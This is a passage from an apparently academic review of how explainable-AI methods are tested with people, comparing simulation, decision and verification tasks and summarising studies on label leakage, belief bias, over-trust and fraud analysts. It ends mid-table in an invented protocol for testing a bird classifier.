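A second experiment, with 48 people, supports the broader point more firmly. Participants saw the highlights for two models and chose which model would perform better. When one of the two was the odd model, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that was not significant. When the weaker model was only mediocre, accuracy fell to 52% with integrated gradients, close to chance, but was still 85% with plain gradients. A comparison that people can settle by common sense therefore doesn't show which explanations help when the answer is less obvious.

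### Should participants see explanations during the test?

The simplest way to stop people from copying the answer from an explanation is to remove the explanation before the test. Hase and Bansal do this, as do Colin and colleagues, who argue that any explanation that leaked the label would otherwise get a perfect score. Pruthi and colleagues agree, and doubt that constraining the predictor while leaving explanations in view would fully solve the problem.

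González and colleagues object that testing people without explanations makes the task too hard. Participants have to work out a general rule from a few explained cases and then apply it from memory. Unless the model is very easy to predict, they argue, nobody can show people enough cases to learn the rule, and participants who haven't learned it fall back on their own beliefs. The test also measures a different activity from the one participants practised, since they practised with explanations. González and colleagues would rather keep the explanations and control leakage by limiting the number of highlighted words.

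Highlighting only ten words is a weak safeguard when the answer is only a few words long. But the concern about difficulty has some support. Arora and colleagues showed people how a model responded to about 225 texts, but training with highlights hardly improved their predictions once the highlights were removed. Pruthi and colleagues note that Hase and Bansal's participants learned from only 16 explained cases at a time, and avoid this limit by training other models on hundreds or thousands of cases to make the predictions.

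However, people can sometimes learn enough from explanations to predict a model's labels better. After training on only 15 images with GradCAM heatmaps, Colin and colleagues' participants predicted the husky and wolf labels much better than people who had trained without heatmaps, even though the test images had none. Being able to look back at the training images probably helped. The same procedure produced no gain for foxes, so how much people can learn depends heavily on the model.

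Participants can struggle even when the explanation stays in view. Baer and colleagues could safely show heatmaps during the test because they had placed the peak or valley at a random position in each curve, so the highlight's position didn't indicate the class. Many participants who saw fully correct heatmaps still scored close to chance.

Falling back on prior beliefs distorts the results less if the system's labels are right on half the test items and wrong on the other half, as in Hase and Bansal's test, because people who rely on those beliefs then score no better than they would by guessing. Leaving explanations out of the test may hide a useful explanation's benefit if people had too little practice with it, while including one that leaks the label can produce a large gain without any learning. For a researcher who wants to know whether people have learned how a system works, missing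 a real effect is usually the safer error, so explanations that could leak should be left out of the test. There is little reason to remove explanations designed so that they cannot leak, such as Baer and colleagues' heatmaps.

### Keeping people's own answers out of the test

Removing explanations from the test prevents leakage but does nothing about belief bias. Researchers have tried several ways to make participants' own views useless.

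Using invented subjects is the most thorough way to remove the influence of prior beliefs. Participants have no existing opinions about what Lage and colleagues' aliens like to eat, or about which of Baer and colleagues' curves belongs to Class A. However, neither study tested a real AI system, so the results aren't direct evidence about methods such as GradCAM or LIME. Invented subjects also don't prevent leakage, because an explanation can include the name of an alien's food as easily as the name of a bird.

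A less drastic option is to use real material that participants know little about, such as the leaves in Colin and colleagues' study. Researchers can then still use a real classifier and real heatmaps. But participants in that study learned to predict most of the leaf labels from examples alone, which left less room for heatmaps to help. A botanist would also bring beliefs to the task that these participants lacked.

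Researchers can also keep familiar photographs and remove the class names, as Kim and colleagues did in HIVE. This may achieve little if people can still recognize what they are looking at. In Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiment, some groups saw "Category A" and "Category B" instead of names such as "flagpole" and "barn". Their predictions were slightly less accurate, and the researchers judged this effect to be unrelated to people's habit of projecting their own answers onto the classifier. These groups also saw example images from each category, so they could usually tell which was the barn. Explanations can even gain more from leakage when the names are missing. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues used language models in place of participants, and the highest scores went to "explanations" that only revealed which name belonged to which numbered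 class.

On most questions, an odd model like the one González and colleagues built gives different answers from the ones people would give themselves, and researchers can still test it with real text and real explanation methods. However, its rule can be stated in one sentence, and the mistakes of models people might actually use rarely follow such a simple pattern. Highlights that help people predict the odd model may not help them predict those mistakes.

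González and colleagues kept a realistic model but added a distractor sentence to each passage that fools reading models but not people. This lowered the strong model's score from 79 to 66 out of 100, so it still answered many questions correctly, and on those a participant's own answer remained a good prediction. The task also became much harder. People matched the strong model's answers 38% of the time without highlights, 52% with integrated gradients and 49% with plain gradients, and only the gain from integrated gradients was significant. Participants with plain gradients gave the true answer 60% of the time, more often than they gave the model's answer, so many of them were apparently still answering the question themselves even with the model's most influential words highlighted.

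## Ecological validity: what simulation tests give up

Even if a simulation test prevented copying, label leakage and belief bias, its score might have little to do with how people behave when they use the system. The last of the four premises behind hiding the label is that the score matters in use. This premise is open to doubt because few people ever need to guess an answer that a system is about to show them.

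Ecological validity is the extent to which the task and behaviour in a study resemble those in the setting the researchers want to learn about. According to *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020), the psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something narrower, the correlation between a sensory cue (such as an image on the retina) and an object in the environment. Psychologists now mostly use it to ask whether an experiment resembles "the real world", often without saying which part of it they mean. Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to name the specific setting.

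Hiding the model's predicted label is unrealistic in some settings but not in others. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system sees its answer. But a pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of a driverless car has to predict whether it will stop, so forward simulation is the real task.

Ecological validity is different from whether a result holds for other people or datasets. Suppose researchers ask online workers to predict a bird classifier's labels from heatmaps, then repeat the test with radiologists and chest X-rays. If the results agree, they generalize across people and images. But the task is no more realistic, because the radiologists are still guessing a classifier's hidden diagnosis, which they don't do at work. *Keep it real*, a paper on methods in cognitive neuroscience, describes Brunswik's complaint about a "double standard": psychologists sample people to generalize to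 a population, but they generally don't sample tasks in the same way. By that reasoning, a simulation study with 1,000 participants still samples only one task.

### What hiding the label changes

Researchers can hide the label and still use real cases and real professionals. What they change is the task, in three ways:

- Participants have a different goal. They try to match the system even when they know it is wrong, whereas at work they would try to get the answer right.
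- They have different information. People who use a system see its answer, often with a confidence score, and can compare it with their own judgement. In a simulation test they have neither, and researchers sometimes give them facts that users would lack, such as the true label.
- They have less freedom to ignore the explanation. A user can accept or reject the answer without reading any further, but someone predicting a hidden answer has less else to go on.

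Losing the freedom to stop reading probably matters most. An explanation that works well for someone who reads it patiently but is too long for a busy reader could produce a large simulation gain and make no difference in a clinic.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted ways of testing explanations into three levels, according to how close they are to a real application.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
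|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job | The real task, or a shortened version of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Participants predict the system's output |
| Functionally grounded | None | None; a computed score stands in for quality | A program counts how many attributes a model uses |

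Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended the functional level mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people had already shown to be understandable. The human-grounded level suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under severe time pressure. Its tasks should "maintain the essence of the target application", but they left open how to tell whether a simplified task does so.

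They did suggest building a large table to find out, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in the cells. Researchers would then look for patterns that show which tasks have similar needs. Each cell requires an experiment in a real application, so the table would be expensive to build. Without something like it, the claim that simulation scores predict usefulness in practice rests on a few direct comparisons.

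### Predicting the AI and deciding with its advice

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) made one such comparison in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong on six of them.

The AI gave two kinds of explanation, and each participant saw both kinds, for 12 plates each. The example-based explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI considered similar. The rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. Either kind could reveal a mistake. In one case, the list included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. In another, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

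In the simulation experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations. The decision figures below come from those 65 people.

| Measure | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy, all plates | 64% | 64% |
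| Simulation accuracy, AI wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Decision accuracy, advice right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision accuracy, advice wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trusted this AI more, simulation | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted this AI more, decisions | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI, simulation | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this AI, decisions | 37% | 63% |

A researcher who had run only the simulation experiment would have found the two kinds of explanation equally good and chosen the example-based kind because people liked it better. In the decision experiment, people liked the rule-based kind better but caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who missed an error had agreed with the AI's wrong answer. The rate of such over-trust was 37% with examples and 52% with rules.

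Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to the effort each kind of explanation requires. People in the simulation experiment rated the rule-based kind as more mentally demanding, but they had to work through it anyway and came to prefer the easier kind. People making their own decisions could avoid the effort by accepting the recommendation, and may have taken a list that looked demanding as a sign of a competent AI.

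A small follow-up gives this account mixed support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example-based explanations, as people in the simulation experiment had. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made the participants think harder about the explanations. However, the participants also agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result.

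### How much the food experiments prove

The experiments show that a simulation test can miss a difference that matters for decisions, but not how often this happens. They compared two kinds of explanation on one subject, which fills two cells in one row of Doshi-Velez and Kim's table. Researchers would need many such comparisons to learn whether simulation scores generally predict performance. The AI was also simulated. The researchers controlled its mistakes and what the explanations revealed about them, so the 15-point gap on wrong advice may depend on how visible they made each error.

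Overall accuracy did not distinguish the two kinds of explanation in either experiment. The experiments' results differ only on the plates that the AI got wrong, and each of the 65 participants saw just three of those plates with each kind of explanation. The 15-point gap in the decision experiment was statistically significant and the 1-point gap in the simulation experiment was not, but Buçinca and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two gaps differ. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the gaps probably do differ. The researchers also repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same pattern of significant results.

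A more serious problem is that the simulation test was weak. Participants saw each plate's true fat content, because the researchers didn't want to test their knowledge of nutrition. Someone who ignored the explanations and compared that number with the threshold would have matched the AI on every plate it got right, giving a simulation accuracy of 75%. The participants averaged 64%. When the AI was wrong, about 60% of their predictions were the true answer, which they could easily work out from the screen. A test that balanced the AI's right and wrong labels and left out the true answers might have revealed a difference between the explanations.

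The reversal in trust and preference is harder to explain away because it appeared in several questions. It is evidence against choosing explanations because people liked them in a simulation test, but weaker evidence against simulation accuracy as a measure.

### Predicting, following and correcting the same model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had each participant predict a model's output and then make a decision with its help, which avoided comparing different people on different tasks. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

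Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a model that multiplied each attribute by a weight and added the results. Some saw a version that used two attributes, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw one that used eight. Half of the participants saw a clear model, with its weights on the screen, and the other half saw a black box. The researchers chose the weights and apartments to make the versions give the same prices in almost every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model looked.

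In the first experiment, 998 people used one of the four versions and 252 had no model. Those with a model went through three steps for each of 12 apartments. They guessed the model's price, saw it, and gave their own estimate. These steps produced three measures:

simulation error = |model's price − participant's guess of it|

deviation = |model's price − participant's own estimate|

correction of mistakes = deviation on apartments that the model badly overpriced

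For the ten ordinary apartments, the averages were as follows.

| Version of the model | Simulation error | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, two attributes | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Clear, eight attributes | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Black box, two attributes | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Black box, eight attributes | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People predicted the prices given by the clear two-attribute model far better than those given by any other version, but they did not follow it more closely. Doing so would have helped them, because the model's prices for these apartments were more accurate than their own.

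The most surprising result involved an apartment the researchers had invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. People with a clear model, who could see that weight on the screen, stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did. The researchers had expected people with the clear model to correct the mistake better.

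The results for predicting the model, following good advice and correcting bad advice therefore differed. People predicted the clear two-attribute model best, but it made no detectable difference to how they followed good advice, and clear models in general made them worse at correcting bad advice. Good prediction can't fully explain the poorer correction, because the clear models included the eight-attribute one, which people predicted worst of all.

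The result on mistakes depends on the procedure. It appeared again when 750 new people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels, but not in a third experiment, in which about 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people in the third experiment had already looked closely at each apartment, whereas the numbers in a clear model may have distracted people in the earlier experiments from the odd number of bathrooms. Those people may also have stuck too closely to their guess of the model's price, which was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate.

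A fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask them to guess the model's price. People with a clear model still corrected its mistakes less than people with a black-box model did, so guessing was not necessary for the effect. When a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, this difference disappeared, which fits the idea that people had overlooked the bathrooms.

These experiments give stronger evidence than the food experiments that a design can improve simulation without improving decisions, because the samples were much larger and, in the first two, the same people did both tasks. However, the "explanation" was the entire formula of a simple model, and the correction result comes from two or three very strange apartments. Neither is typical of most studies, which use heatmaps and written reasons.

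### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Only a few studies have tested explanations on people doing their own jobs. Two of them used the same three professional fraud analysts and the same online retailer but reached different conclusions.

The retailer's model gives each purchase a fraud score. The company automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high ones, and analysts review the uncertain ones in between. Both studies used past purchases from this middle band, for which the researchers knew whether fraud had occurred. The analysts first worked from the transaction records alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six attributes, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. LIME and two similar methods, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, generated the lists.

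Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, measured accuracy and speed on 1,300 transactions, selected so that half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, thought this set-up was still too far from the analysts' work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, increased the sample to 500 transactions per condition, and let analysts refer suspicious purchases to a senior colleague, as they normally could. They also added two kinds of meaningless explanation, one listing attributes picked at random and the other listing details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

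Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer:

revenue lost = expected loss from wrong decisions ÷ expected revenue if every decision were right

After consulting the analysts and the retailer's data, Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of approving a fraudulent purchase at three times its price. Blocking a legitimate one cost 0.8 times its price, which allowed for the chance that the customer would pay another way or never come back. Approving a legitimate purchase was worth four times its price, including the customer's future spending.

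| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Revenue lost, 15% fraud | Time per decision, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
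| Score and random attributes | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant details | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

When half of the transactions were fraudulent, the score made analysts less accurate, and the explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. At the real fraud rate, the score made analysts more accurate, and adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue over the score alone. The three real explanation methods, taken together, slowed the analysts down. Real explanations also did no better than meaningless ones on revenue or accuracy, although analysts felt more confident with the real ones.

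The choice of measure matters as much as the fraud rate, because accuracy in this setting is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps the business. An analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time at the real fraud rate, which is higher than every accuracy in the table. But if fraudulent and honest purchases cost the same on average, that analyst would lose about 13% on the revenue measure, which is worse than the result in every condition.

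Balanced samples help researchers detect participants who always give the same answer, but Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that analysts who are used to a low fraud rate may make worse judgements when half of the cases are fraudulent. The same problem can arise in verification tests with equal numbers of right and wrong labels, if participants have learned on the job how often the system is wrong.

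The later study used realistic data, users and costs, but it included only three analysts, everyone available at the partner company. Its results are therefore weak evidence about analysts elsewhere. All three saw the conditions in roughly the same order, and they seemed to get better at ignoring explanations as the study went on. Unlike at work, they received no feedback on their mistakes, and one found the experiment much less stressful than live reviewing. The model was also uncertain about most of the purchases, so the explanations may have had little useful reasoning to reveal.

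Neither fraud study included a simulation test, so they can't show whether one would have been misleading. Their results still make it risky to infer usefulness from a simulation gain. LIME raised simulation accuracy by about 11 points when Hase and Bansal's students predicted an income classifier's outputs, but it gave the fraud analysts no measurable benefit. The people, data and models all differed, and any of these could explain the contrast.

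### Verification studies can be unrealistic too

Defenders of simulation can reply that showing participants the AI's label does not make an experiment realistic. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and about half of the researchers acknowledged the limits of using lay participants or tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. About seven experiments used a simulated AI. Buçinca and colleagues call their decision task the "actual" one, but the participants were online workers, the AI advising them was simulated, and no one was going to eat the food in the task.

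Realism has several parts. A simulation test with fraud analysts and real transactions would have more realistic participants and materials than a verification test with students and invented transactions. But it would still not show how often analysts accept a wrong score without reading the explanation.

Many studies use less realistic tests because realistic ones take up experts' time. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who both worked on the later fraud study, recall that the analysts had to take time away from their regular jobs. For a project on matching submitted papers with suitable reviewers, their group therefore began with lay participants and a simplified task designed with an expert on peer review. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, but that group made worse decisions than participants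 who saw only the model's scores. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's work, improved decisions. A simplified task can evidently expose a poor explanation if it keeps the decision that users will face.

### Is predicting the system a minimum requirement?

The most ambitious defence of simulation is that people can't use a system well unless they can predict it. Baer and colleagues agree, calling this a "minimal requirement", and accept that they gave up ecological validity for control by using invented curves. Amarasinghe and colleagues disagree, and think being able to predict the AI is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for explanations to help people decide.

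When people must rely on a system before they see what it does, the requirement that explanations let them predict its behavior is convincing. A hospital manager who decides which scans a system may process unsupervised needs to anticipate where it will fail, and so does a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

A simulation test is much less convincing when the AI's answer is on the screen, because people then need to judge whether the answer is right, not predict it. Fok and Weld's maze path helps people make that judgment but gives them no way to predict how the system will solve another maze. The apartment experiments also suggest that the two abilities differ. People predicted a black-box model less accurately than a clear two-attribute model, but they were better at correcting a serious mistake when the model was a black box.

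Baer and colleagues limit their claim to tests in which participants have no knowledge of the subject, which makes it harder to generalize from the test to practice. Users often have such knowledge, and an explanation may help only in combination with it. A birdwatcher who sees a heatmap centred on a branch can reject "purple finch" without being able to predict the classifier's answer for any other photograph.

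The disagreement matters to developers who use cheap simulation tests to choose which explanations to include in an expensive trial with professionals. Dropping the explanations that fail is reasonable if users will have to predict what the system will do. But if users will be checking answers they can see, developers could drop an explanation like the maze path before anyone had tried it on the task it was good for.

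## Designs that keep the decision but hold back the label

Participants can make a real decision without first seeing the AI's, as in HIVE's task with four unnamed candidates. Other researchers withhold the label for the whole task, or until participants have given their own answer. While the label is hidden, participants can't copy it, and the score still measures whether they decide correctly.

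| Design | What participants don't see | For how long | What researchers score | What remains unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | The label | The whole task | The decision, and sometimes later learning | Most systems show their answer |
| Evidence for every option | The label | The whole task | The decision, and matches with the unseen label | Most systems show their answer |
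| Answer first | The label and explanation | Until they have answered | The final decision | Busy people may not form their own answer first |
| Staged reveal | The label, then the explanation | One step each | The decision at every step | Nobody answers the same question three times at work |
| Evidence on request | The evidence behind a visible label | Until they click | Whether they use the label | Someone has already collected the evidence |

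Some of these designs are also proposed for products. For example, a hospital could use software that shows the AI's diagnosis only after the doctor has entered their own. An answer-first study would be realistic for that hospital, but not for one where doctors see the AI's diagnosis immediately.

### An explanation without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people think about an AI's explanations by measuring whether they learn from them. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient such as fat. Each question depended on one fact about food, for instance that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first and third without help and received some form of help with the second.

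The improvement from the first question to the second measures the immediate benefit of the help, and that from the first to the third measures learning. Gajos and Mamykina expressed both as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 50% to 75% correct counts as 0.5. In three experiments with 221 to 268 people each, they compared each of three kinds of AI help with just telling people afterwards whether they had been right.

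| AI help with the second question | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions at the time, but only the explanation on its own led to significantly more learning than right-or-wrong feedback. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who see a recommendation can act on it without working through the explanation. Someone who is told only that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still has to work out which meal this favours.

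The evidence for this account is indirect because each experiment tested only one kind of AI help. The layout also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise. This may have affected what people read.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated AI was always right, so anyone who followed its explanation reached the correct answer. Participants also learned about food, not about how the AI works. The experiments therefore show that hiding a label can make people use an explanation, but not that hiding it protects them when the explanation is misleading.

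*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with written reasoning. Twenty volunteers judged how much one member of an online community trusted another, using a network of known trust ratings. They answered 12 questions twice, once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning and once without. The researchers removed the model's final answer from the reasoning "to encourage careful reading". Accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73% when volunteers had the reasoning.

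None of the volunteers in this study saw the final answer, so the study can't show whether removing it made people read more carefully. The reasoning may also have revealed the answer. In a larger test on the same data, the three models that supplied the reasoning were right about two-thirds of the time, so volunteers could have done better by working out the model's answer and copying it. The averages combine questions the model got right with those it got wrong, so they can't be used to measure over-trust.

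### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that explaining one hidden answer does not help people with the alternatives. The paper proposes that systems instead offer evidence for and against whichever options a person is considering.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this idea with 302 people. Each person judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age and location. A model made the same judgement and was wrong about half of the houses. Its evidence came as a number for each feature and price class:

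weight of evidence = log(how common the feature is in this price class ÷ how common it is in the other classes)

A good location has a positive weight for "high" if it is twice as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, and an equally large negative weight if it is half as common.

One group saw the model's label and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the label, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices, also without the label.

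| | Label and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden label only | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Matches with right labels minus matches with wrong ones | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows how well people told the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Hiding the label reduced over-trust by 20 points but raised under-reliance by 23, so people followed the model less often without getting better at choosing when to follow it. Showing them evidence for all three prices did make them better at choosing, and it slightly improved a score that rewards people for being confident only when they are right.

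In the two groups without a label, "over-trust" means matching the model's wrong answer without having seen it. A participant can do that by making the same mistake independently. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear how many matches would have happened anyway.

In a second experiment, 95 people also wrote down their reasons. Those who saw only the evidence for a hidden label often ignored the evidence and judged from the features of the house. Le and colleagues think it was hard to interpret evidence without knowing which price it supported. Gajos and Mamykina's explanations pointed more directly to one of the meals, which may be why their participants used them.

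Showing evidence for every option can also reveal the predicted label. When the price classes are equally common, as they were here, the model predicts the class with the highest total weight of evidence, so people can find the prediction by adding up the weights. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the true price was high. They had read the evidence rather than just copied a label, but it led them to the same mistake as the model.

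*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from a similar design. In Germany, 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. One group could click to see evidence for and against, without a recommendation. Their average error score was 0.23, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Participants without AI scored 0.20, and those who saw only the AI's estimate scored 0.17. These differences were not significant, and four estimates per participant are too few for a precise comparison.

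Only 57 of the 91 people in the click-to-see group opened the evidence in every round. The task also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. Covering every option could therefore help less than it could with three house prices.

Measuring accuracy may also miss a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without AI help. But people who received the AI's recommendations, which were right 70% of the time, needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people with no AI. They were also the slowest group, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

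Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". However, participants were generally very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations made them somewhat less reluctant. Whether the lower threshold is harmful depends on whether a false alarm is worse than a miss, and the puzzles had no penalty for either error.

### Answering before seeing the label

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) delayed the label instead of removing it. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The researchers call these delays cognitive forcing, a term from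 medicine for measures that interrupt quick, automatic judgements.

| Finding the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Delayed suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-trust | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Delays reduced over-trust, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Delays made no clear difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right, which would have offset most of the gain on meals where it was wrong.

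The figures for delayed suggestions combine all three delays, and the researchers found no significant differences among the delays. The experiment is therefore better evidence for delaying the label in general than for asking people to answer first. People rated the delayed versions as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Asking people to answer first may make them rely more on their own knowledge without making them read the explanation. This would fit Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment, in which people who answered first made better final decisions but showed no measurable learning from the explanations.

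The benefit is also unreliable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. Answering first can increase under-reliance. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who first made their own assessment were less likely to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

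### Revealing the label and the explanation separately

If the label and explanation appear together, either could cause a change of answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two effects by showing the AI's answer before the explanation. Each of 27 students worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They could change their choice after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a paragraph from a language model.

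| | Alone | After the label | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The label raised accuracy by 12 points without raising confidence. The explanation raised only confidence, but if participants had seen both at once, researchers might have attributed the whole accuracy gain to the explanation.

Students had already answered twice when the explanation appeared, so the last step measures only what the explanation added for people who knew the label. If the explanation had come first, it might have produced some of the gain itself. The sample was also small, and each half of the experiment ended once a student had disagreed with the AI four times, so students who often disagreed saw fewer puzzles.

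The result also does not apply to every kind of explanation or task. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with the AI's answer visible from the start and wrong on four of them. Students who saw only the answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right. When the AI was wrong, students who saw the explanation answered correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. The researchers suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. But the two experiments also used different models, and each LSAT group had only 20 students.

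### Fact-checking with the evidence one click away

A realistic decision task doesn't test an explanation if people can make the decision without it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while preparing *Show me the evidence*, a study of AI fact-checking. In early trials, people saw an AI's verdict on a claim, sometimes with an explanation, and could read the evidence behind it. They then said whether the claim was true. Many ignored the AI and concentrated on the evidence, because it was enough to answer the question.

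The researchers therefore changed the question and, in the main experiment, asked 208 people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Participants had five minutes per claim. The verdict was visible from the start and was wrong for four of the eight claims. Two evidence documents stayed hidden until participants clicked on them. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

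People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates, but it did affect how much people read. In the group without a written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Written explanations apparently replaced some of the reading without making people noticeably more likely to use a wrong verdict.

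Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, only about 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. Their participants could open short documents on the same page, which probably explains much of the difference. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself reduced over-trust. The 36% may be lower than it would be in an ordinary verification test, because participants could choose "do more research" instead of using a verdict or judging it wrong.

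### A combined protocol for the bird classifier

These results suggest how a study of the finch classifier could include simulation, decision and verification. In this invented protocol, all participants first study 20 photographs with the classifier's labels, and half also see heatmaps. The test uses 24 new photographs, 12 that the classifier labels correctly and 12 that it labels incorrectly. In the first two stages, each photograph comes with four species names, which always include the true and predicted labels.

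Participants go through all 24 photographs three times, without feedback:

1. In the simulation stage, they see only the photograph and choose the species they think the classifier will name.
2. In the decision stage, the heatmap group also sees the heatmap, and everyone chooses the species they think the bird is.
3. In the verification stage, the classifier's label appears as well, and participants say whether it is right.

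Participants don't see the heatmap in the first stage because it could reveal the label. They complete each stage for all the photographs before starting the next stage, because seeing the label for one photograph would help them predict the label for another.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether training with heatmaps helped people learn the classifier's habits | Whether this knowledge helps them identify birds or catch errors |
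| Decision | Whether heatmaps help people identify birds before they see the label | Whether people would keep their answer after seeing a different label |
| Verification | Whether people catch errors after making their own decision | How often they would accept a wrong label that they saw from the start |

Using the same photographs throughout also lets researchers compare a person's three answers to each one. For the house finch that the classifier mislabels as a purple finch, four patterns of answers are especially informative.

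| Simulation | Decision | Verification | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple finch | House finch | Rejects the label | The person expected the error and caught it |
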